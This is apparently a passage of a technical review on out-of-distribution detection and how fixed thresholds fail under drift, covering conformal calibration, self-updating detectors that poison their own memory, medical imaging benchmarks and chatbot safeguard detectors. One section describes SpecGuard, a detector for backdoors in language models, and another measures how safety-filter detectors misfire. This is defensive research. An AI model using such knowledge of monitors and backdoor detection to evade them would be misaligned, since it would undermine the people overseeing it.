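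Wang tested both cases at a nominal error rate of 10%. In a simulated regression problem, 20% of the calibration points came from another source with unusual inputs but small prediction errors. Their low scores pulled the threshold down and raised the error rate to 12.9%. A filter based only on the inputs removed almost all of these points and 1% of the clean ones, and the rate fell to 10.5%, compared with 10.2% for clean data. A stricter filter, which removed 5% of the clean points, gave a rate of 11.4% because it distorted the clean data more and had hardly any more contamination to remove.

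Another test used US census records, with California as the target and Texas, New York and Florida as sources of contamination. Three common filters kept about 95% of the records from each group and changed coverage by at most 0.05 percentage points. Coverage was already close to 90% before filtering, so there was little to correct.

An engineer generally can't calculate these effects from a contaminated sample alone. Wang's guarantees require either limits on each component from another source or a separate sample that someone has checked. They also assume that the clean part of the calibration data matches the inputs the system will receive, so trimming an old reference set wouldn't correct for drift.

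### Detectors that learn from their own decisions

A memory bank is a store of feature vectors that a detector compares with each new input. In the nearest-neighbour method, the bank holds ID training data and never changes. Two newer methods add inputs from the unlabelled stream to the bank.

*Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a self-updating detector called AdaODD. It adds inputs that look clearly in-distribution (ID) or clearly out-of-distribution (OOD) to one bank, and leaves out those near the threshold. AdaODD multiplies the distance to stored outliers by a large factor, because otherwise a new outlier close to a stored one would have a near neighbour and look ID. Because AdaODD computes scores from the bank it updates, one mistaken addition can lead to others.

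*OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a separate dictionary of suspected outliers. It treats a new input as more suspicious if it is far from the ID data or close to a dictionary entry. When the dictionary is full, a new input gets in only if it looks stranger than the least strange entry, which it then replaces. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and clearly different images as outliers, the method missed 24.7% of outliers at an FPR of 5%, compared with 53.7% for ordinary nearest neighbours.

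The danger is that the dictionary fills with ID inputs. New ID inputs then resemble its contents and look more like OOD inputs, so the detector may add more of them.

### The feedback rule

Balachandran calls this self-poisoning and describes it with one number, the impurity ρ. For a dictionary of outliers, ρ is the share of entries that are really ID. He assumes that the share of wrong additions depends on the current impurity as

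q(ρ) = a + bρ

where a is the share of wrong additions when the dictionary is clean, and b measures how strongly existing mistakes cause new ones. If a batch adds m entries and brings the total to n, the impurity moves on average a fraction m/n of the way from ρ to q(ρ). It stops changing when q(ρ) = ρ, which gives

ρ = a/(1 − b)

For a = 0.10 and b = 0.5, 10% of the first additions are wrong, but the impurity settles at 20%. With b = 0.8, it settles at 50%. If b is at least 1, or a is at least 1 − b, the dictionary eventually consists almost entirely of mistakes. Balachandran proves convergence by treating the dictionary as a kind of Pólya urn, a random process in which drawing a ball of one colour adds more balls of that colour.

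### How far the dictionaries collapsed

He then simulated simplified versions of both methods in his 96 settings. His dictionary adds the strangest-looking inputs from every batch, always the same share, and discards its oldest entries. On streams with bursts of outliers and contamination of at most 10%, its AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than that of the same detector without updates, and 0.114 lower with new random seeds. In both runs, more than 90% of the dictionary's entries were ID. A similar detector that adds the most ordinary-looking inputs to an ID bank lost only 0.026, or 0.028 with the new seeds.

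The thresholds also failed, because they stayed fixed while updates to the banks changed the scores. The FPR of the ID-bank version scattered widely on both sides of 10%, while that of the dictionary version fell close to zero. Balachandran doesn't explain the fall, and his account of the feedback suggests that the FPR should rise, since ID entries in the dictionary should raise the scores of other ID inputs.

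His fitted values don't quite support his claim of complete poisoning either. Pooling 4.3 million additions gave a = 0.048 and b = 0.947, so the equilibrium is 0.048/0.053, or about 91%. He states that a is at least 1 − b in every setting, which would make the equilibrium 100%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because it could raise the equilibrium only to 92%. The fits by encoder family imply 85% to 87% for three families and complete poisoning only for documents. An equilibrium near 91% agrees with the impurity he measured.

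The separate fits for each contamination rate are more informative. The last column follows from his coefficients.

| Contamination π | a | b | Equilibrium impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

At 1% contamination, feedback causes almost none of the wrong additions. Even with a clean dictionary, 94% of additions would be wrong, because the rule adds a fixed share of each batch whether or not the batch contains outliers. If the rule adds 10% of all inputs and only 1% are outliers, at least 90% of the additions must be ID. At 5% contamination, the minimum is 50%. These minimums are close to the fitted values of a, although they assume a 10% share and Balachandran tried several, with larger shares reducing AUROC more. In streams with at most 5% contamination, the average AUROC loss rose from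 0.08 when the dictionary took 5% of each batch to 0.37 when it took half.

Pooling data from different contamination rates can by itself produce a slope near 1, so the pooled slope of 0.947 doesn't establish that the process is close to runaway feedback. At each rate, the dictionary is usually near its equilibrium, where q(ρ) equals ρ. Points from several equilibria therefore lie close to a line with slope 1, even if feedback at each rate is weak. Balachandran also attributes the slope to the admission rule, but still describes these detectors as "near-critical by design".

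He reports that in all 96 settings the theory correctly predicted the contamination rate at which impurity first reaches one half. That rate was about 1%, the lowest in his grid. Impurity could have reached one half at any lower rate, so the agreement is weak evidence for the theory.

### Differences from the published methods

Yang and colleagues score candidates for their dictionary by distance from a fixed ID dictionary, so the entries already added don't affect what gets in. This removes the feedback that b describes. They also don't add a fixed share of each batch, and a real outlier can displace ID entries that look less strange.

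The dictionary can still fill up with ID inputs when there are few outliers. Yang and colleagues gave this as the reason detection worsened when they made the dictionary very large. They also mixed 100 outliers at random into 10,000 ID images, and the AUROC settled after the first few batches. If the dictionary had 2,048 places, as in their main ImageNet tests, it was at least 95% ID when full. High impurity may therefore do less harm in their method than in Balachandran's version, but this test compared different starting dictionaries and had no long stretches without outliers. Balachandran's results are stronger evidence that adding a fixed share of every batch is dangerous than that the published method fails.

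### A gate with a frozen reference set

Balachandran's remedy, called WARDEN, decides what to add by comparing each input only with a fixed set of known ID inputs. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Compute a conformal p-value for each input from the original score and the frozen reference set.
2. Convert it to an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 for ID inputs. WARDEN uses 0.1 × p^(−0.9), so smaller p-values give larger e-values.
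3. Sort the e-values of the K inputs from largest to smallest, and find the largest k for which the k-th is at least K/(δk), where δ is 10%.
4. Add those k inputs to the dictionary.

Every addition needs an e-value of at least 10, or a p-value of at most 0.6%. This calculation doesn't use the dictionary's contents, so wrong entries can't make further wrong entries more likely. Limiting the expected share of mistakes in each batch would not be enough by itself, because a rule could meet that limit by adding nothing in most batches and only ID inputs in the rest, which would still fill the dictionary with mistakes.

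The gate worked in the main experiments, where the impurity never exceeded 11.1%, but it is very strict. With 1,500 reference inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,501, which gives an e-value of 72. In a batch of 64, step 3 requires the k-th e-value to be at least 640/k, so the gate adds no inputs to the dictionary unless at least nine score higher than nearly the whole reference set. At 1% contamination, with outliers arriving at random, a batch almost never contains nine outliers, and the dictionary stays practically empty.

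WARDEN's mean FPR was 5.6% at a nominal level of 10%. It splits the 10% between two tests, one on the original score and one on closeness to the dictionary. The second test almost never adds a detection, so WARDEN behaves much like the original detector with α = 5%. WARDEN is the more conservative of the two self-updating detectors compared earlier, so it caught fewer outliers there. Its AUROC can't fall because it still ranks inputs by the original score.

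The gate also needs ID data that match current conditions. Balachandran used held-out ID test data, but after drift, a system could get such data only if someone identified which current inputs were ID. With 1,500 of those inputs, an engineer could set the threshold directly, without a dictionary, and expect an FPR between 8% and 12%. If the reference set predates the drift, the test on the original score has the same error as the old threshold.

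In another experiment, he moved the outliers' features toward those of nearby ID inputs, as an attacker might. The gate kept the dictionary clean and the FPR didn't rise, but the TPR fell from 61.5% to 21.6% when the outliers moved a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% when they moved three quarters.

### Medical images where updating helped

In *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila report gains from updating a detector with unlabelled images. They tested on chest X-rays, finger X-rays and retinal photographs. Their method, CSO, averaged an AUROC of 88.6% over time, compared with 84.7% for a standard detector that was never updated. Another updating method, AdaODD, averaged 86.4%. Four others did no better on average than the standard detector.

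Part of CSO's advantage may come from its starting score, which beat the standard detector's on CIFAR-10 before any updates (87.6% against 86.0%). But on chest X-rays CSO also improved as images arrived, so updating probably contributed.

Whitening doesn't explain the disagreement with Balachandran, who found that updating brought no gain on well-whitened features. CSO's initial score is also a nearest-neighbour distance with whitening and the same kind of shrinkage. Several other conditions differ:

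- **Outliers were common.** They made up 10% or 20% of the new images in the main tests, and at least 10% in the others. Balachandran's dictionary did worst at 1%.
- **Mistakes weren't permanent.** CSO relabels all the images it has collected at every step, so a better detector can correct earlier errors.
- **A few suspected outliers had little influence.** CSO gives them less weight when its estimate of their distribution is unstable, and moves gradually toward an ordinary two-class classifier as more arrive.
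- **The runs were short.** Each had five or ten updates and at most 500 new images.

The first difference may matter most. CSO labels an image as OOD if its score exceeds a threshold that 95% of the training images pass. Suppose this threshold flags 5% of healthy images and half of the diseased ones. Then 29% of the images labelled as OOD are healthy at 20% contamination, 47% at 10%, and 91% at 1%. So at 1% contamination, the images labelled as OOD are about as impure with an absolute threshold as with Balachandran's fixed share. Relabelling and cautious weighting might still limit the harm, but Doorenbos and colleagues didn't test streams with so few outliers.

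They also reported only AUROC and FPR@95, so their results don't show whether a threshold chosen before an update keeps its nominal FPR afterwards. Each update changes the score, so a clinic would have to reset the threshold every time, even if its scanner and patients stayed the same.

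## Observations of fixed thresholds when real data change

In most of the experiments so far, researchers created the drift by dividing or altering a dataset. Data from hospitals, chatbots and power grids contain changes that nobody designed. Some studies of such data measure the FPR at a threshold fixed beforehand, while others report only how well a detector ranks inputs.

### New scanners in medical images

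The full-spectrum setting of OpenOOD v1.5 defines in-distribution images by their labels, so images of familiar classes count as in-distribution even if their appearance has changed. It measures only how well a detector ranks in-distribution images against out-of-distribution ones, not the false-positive rate at a threshold set before the change.

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on microscope slides, videos of gallbladder surgery and brain scans to measure how well each told altered images from ordinary ones. They argue that medical training data are often too scarce for a classifier to cope with a new scanner, so flagging its images may be more useful than accepting them. Under the label rule used here, however, those flags are false positives, so a detector that does well on this test will raise many false alarms after a hospital changes its equipment.

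Their main measure is AUROC, but it does set limits on the FPR. Each altered image scores above some share of the ordinary images, and the AUROC, A, is the average of these shares. An altered image below the threshold scores above at most 1 − α of the ordinary images, and one above the threshold scores above at least that many. It follows that

1 − (1 − A)/α ≤ FPR on altered images ≤ A/(1 − α)

The table shows these limits applied to three of the detectors, at a threshold that flags 10% of ordinary images. MDSEns measures distances at every layer of the network instead of only near the output.

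| Change in the images | Maximum softmax probability | Nearest-neighbour distance | MDSEns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides from other scanners | AUROC 0.53, FPR 0–59% | AUROC 0.58, FPR 0–64% | AUROC 0.99, FPR at least 92% |
| Smoke during surgery | AUROC 0.32, FPR 0–36% | AUROC 0.34, FPR 0–38% | AUROC 0.65, FPR 0–72% |
| Brain scans from another scanner or MRI setting | AUROC 0.37, FPR 0–41% | AUROC 0.99, FPR at least 88% | AUROC 1.00, FPR about 100% |

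An AUROC near 1 means the old threshold flags nearly every altered image, but one near 0.5 barely constrains the FPR. How badly a threshold fails after a scanner change therefore depends heavily on which score the detector uses.

MDSEns was the best of the 24 detectors at finding outliers, and Gutbrod and colleagues think this is largely because it detects differences in equipment. When both the scanner and the tumour type changed, its AUROC was usually close to 1. When the tumour type changed but the scanner did not, its AUROC fell to between 0.72 and 0.74. A hospital that chose the top-ranked detector overall would get the one most likely to flag every image from a new machine.

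On the surgical videos, 18 of the 24 detectors had an AUROC below 0.5, so they tended to score smoky frames as more ordinary than clear ones. This could be a real case of downward drift, which Balachandran's experiments lack. But four of the five operations in the smoky test set had also supplied clear frames for training, while the clear test frames came from an operation that was not in the training data. The smoky frames may have scored as more ordinary because the network was trained on clear frames from most of the same operations.

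Deciding which images are ID and which are OOD also takes some judgement in this benchmark. It treats brain scans made with a different MRI setting as altered ID images, but treats CT scans of the same patients as OOD because a classifier trained on MRI scans would probably be unreliable on CT.

### Prompts from real users

Tehabsim and colleagues directly measured the FPR of five chatbot safeguard detectors on each of four language models. They set thresholds for α = 5% using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the FPR on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages that people had sent to a chatbot.

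| Detector | What its score uses | FPR on ToxicChat, across four models |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | Similarity to stored harmless and harmful prompts | 11.6–27.2% |
| Linear probe | A classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 12.4–19.8% |
| GradSafe | Gradients compared with those of safe and unsafe prompts | 7.8–30.4% |
| HiddenDetect | The model's hidden states | 2.6–9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | How unpredictable the text is | 12.2–17.4% |

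On held-out Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR stayed close to 5%, so the threshold worked on the kind of data used to set it. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had an FPR above about 9%, the most that chance could explain. On WildChat, a separate collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 had an FPR above 5%.

A detector's FPR can differ greatly between language models. GradSafe flagged 7.8% of harmless ToxicChat prompts on Llama-2 and 30.4% on Mistral, although it needed adapting for every model except Llama-2. An operator who changes the language model therefore can't assume the FPR measured on the old one still applies.

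Part of the failure resembles what happens when a threshold is calibrated on training data. MTK and the linear probe use Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. The team calibrated on different Dolly prompts, but these still scored lower than real users' messages, which made the threshold too low. This can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity uses no stored examples and its FPR still more than doubled.

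The small calibration set doesn't explain the gap either. When the team calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, its FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold. The results also hardly changed when they removed WildChat prompts with obvious signs of an attack, in case mislabelled attacks had inflated the FPR.

With thresholds set on about 1,000 harmless ToxicChat prompts, MTK's FPR on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. Thresholds also carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either. But this recalibration used prompts already labelled as harmless, so it doesn't test a label-free method. The traffic also didn't change over time, and the mismatch between curated and real prompts would exist from the day a service opened.

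### When users change tasks

Normal traffic can also change because people start using a model for something else. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input switches on. The detector uses a technique that already saves time in many services: a small model proposes the next few pieces of text, and the large model accepts or rejects them. It raises an alarm when the large model accepts an unusually low share of the proposals.

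On harmless requests, the average acceptance rate ranged from about 0.68 for summaries to 0.83 for mathematics problems. Mathematical text is more predictable, so the two models agree more often. The detector still ranked backdoor activity well, with an AUROC of 0.87 for summaries and at least 0.96 for chat, mathematics and programming.

Wen and colleagues report no FPR for a threshold carried from one task to another, but the effect could be large. If acceptance rates for each task were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold at an acceptance rate of 0.70 that flags 10% of harmless mathematics problems would flag about 59% of harmless summaries. A threshold set to flag 10% of harmless summaries would flag only 0.3% of harmless mathematics problems, making the detector less sensitive than it needed to be.

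They recommend recalibrating on recent, representative traffic. In a service with many kinds of users, the mix of tasks could change within a day, and a threshold based on last week's average would then be wrong much of the time. Setting a separate threshold for each task would avoid this if the service could tell the tasks apart.

### A Polish classifier on other collections

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) built a classifier that detects five categories of harmful Polish text. They chose its thresholds on half of a labelled validation set and measured an FPR of 5.5% on safe texts in the other half. They then used the same thresholds on four public collections. The table also gives results for Sójka, another Polish classifier whose thresholds came from the same validation set. A text is flagged if its score for any category exceeds that category's threshold.

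| Collection | Texts it counts as harmless | FPR, Baszta | FPR, Sójka |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLEJ CBD | Texts without cyberbullying | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| PolyGuard-PL | Machine-translated prompts labelled harmless | 35.7% | 19.7% |
| HateCheck-PL | Test sentences that resemble hate speech | 57.8% | 74.5% |
| BAN-PL | Forum posts that moderators left up | 85.5% | 23.0% |

Drift explains only part of this increase in FPR. Many BAN-PL forum posts contain swearing, which Baszta may correctly flag under its category for vulgar language, but these flags count as false positives if moderators allowed the posts. HateCheck-PL consists of deliberately difficult sentences, so its FPR doesn't represent ordinary traffic. KLEJ CBD is the fairest comparison, and its FPR was about twice as high as the validation set's. The validation figure may be slightly too low, because 4.7% of the validation texts also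 appeared in the training data.

The false-positive rate depends heavily on the data used to set the thresholds. Górski and colleagues also fitted thresholds to a collection of 520 requests, of which 505 involved crime and almost none were safe. With these thresholds, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime, compared with 5.5% of safe texts when the same network used thresholds from the validation set. They had chosen the thresholds for the best balance of correct and missed detections, and with so few safe texts, false alarms carried almost no penalty.

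For texts about self-harm, the average probability from an earlier version of the classifier also fell from 0.81 on validation data to 0.27 on the 520 requests, although the AUROC was still 0.94. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would therefore miss many texts that the classifier ranked well. These errors are missed detections, not false positives. The AUROC mostly compares self-harm texts with other harmful requests, so it doesn't show how well the classifier separates self-harm texts from safe ones.

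### System logs over several months

The clearest evidence of change over time comes from computer security, where a detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. Han, Wang and colleagues, in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (2023), studied what happens when normal activity changes. Their system, OWAD, works as follows:

1. Convert each detector output into the share of old normal inputs that looked at least as abnormal, which is essentially a conformal p-value.
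2. Compare the distribution of these values in old and new data. Shuffle the old and new inputs together many times to see how large a difference chance would produce.
3. If the difference is too large for chance, select a small set of new inputs that best accounts for it, and ask a person to remove any anomalies.
4. Update the detector with the remaining inputs, while limiting changes to the parts of the network that matter for old activity that is still normal.

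The conversion in step 1 makes changes easier to detect. Without it, the test missed real changes in network traffic and supercomputer logs, where most raw outputs lay in a narrow range.

For the supercomputer logs, Han, Wang and colleagues updated the detector once, using labels for at most 30% of the new data. Because many log entries were identical, they needed to label fewer than a thousand entries. At the time of the update, OWAD reduced false positives from 2,404 to 1,491. Two test periods later, the original detector produced 6,585 false positives and the updated one 2,519. Missed anomalies also fell slightly, from 135 to 120 at the time of the update and from 39 to 35 two periods later. Retraining on old and new data with the same number of labels reduced false positives much less, to 2,238 and 6,213.

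They also tested OWAD on logs from a Chinese power-grid operator, collected over 18 weeks starting in October 2021. The table gives the number of false positives on three devices. The last column shows the result in week 18 after an update in week 9.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
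| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

These are counts, so more log entries could explain part of each increase. But normal activity on device C is unlikely to have grown 45-fold in eight weeks. With the update, devices B and C had over 90% fewer false positives in week 18 than without it, though still more than in week 1.

OWAD changes the detector, and a new threshold alone might not have achieved the same result. In the supercomputer test, the detector flagged a log entry if it wasn't among the nine that the network ranked most likely to come next. New kinds of entry appeared after the sixth month. A network that wasn't trained on them will give them very low probabilities, and a threshold loose enough to accept them would accept almost anything.

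The team reports only the area under the ROC curve for ten years of network traffic collected at Kyoto University, so the results don't show how many false alarms a fixed threshold would have raised. The traffic changed a great deal. UDP, a basic internet protocol for sending data, accounted for about 1% of connections until 2010, less than 0.2% from 2011 to 2013, and over 85% in 2014 and 2015. The team considered it sufficient to label 10% of the new data, or 5,000 connections a year.

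### Alarms that do not reset the threshold

The comparison in step 2 needs no labels, so an operator could run it continuously as an alarm. The alarm would show only that the data have changed, not what the new threshold should be. It also can't distinguish drift from an attack, because the new data may include anomalies, and OWAD leaves that decision to a person.

An alarm of this kind can also miss changes that raise the number of false positives. On device A, false positives rose from 14 to 79, but the test found no significant change. The test compares whole distributions, while false positives depend only on the most abnormal inputs. If two batches contain 10,000 normal entries each, and the share above the threshold rises from 0.1% to 0.56%, false alarms rise from 10 to 56. But in a histogram whose 20 bins each start with 5% of the entries, the bin for the most abnormal entries grows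 only to 5.46%. That increase is about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the difference between two such batches.

The opposite error is possible too. If the scores of ordinary inputs rise slightly but stay well below the threshold, the test may raise an alarm even though the FPR hasn't changed. Counting the flagged inputs alongside the test would help with both errors.

None of the studies in this section reset a threshold from unlabelled live data and then checked its FPR. The earlier label-free tests on synthetic speech and phishing email come closest, but they used stored collections whose labels were all known to the researchers. The ToxicChat data would allow a similar test. If attacks made up 2% of the prompts and the threshold flagged 5% of the whole stream, the formula for the plain stream quantile gives an FPR between 3.1% and 5.1%, apart from sampling error, whereas the FPR observed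 with the Dolly threshold was as high as 30.4%.

A test on a running system would be harder, because someone would have to label inputs to learn which were in-distribution (ID), and label many more to find enough rare outliers. Researchers could reduce that work by adding known outliers to the stream, but those might be easier or harder to detect than naturally occurring ones.
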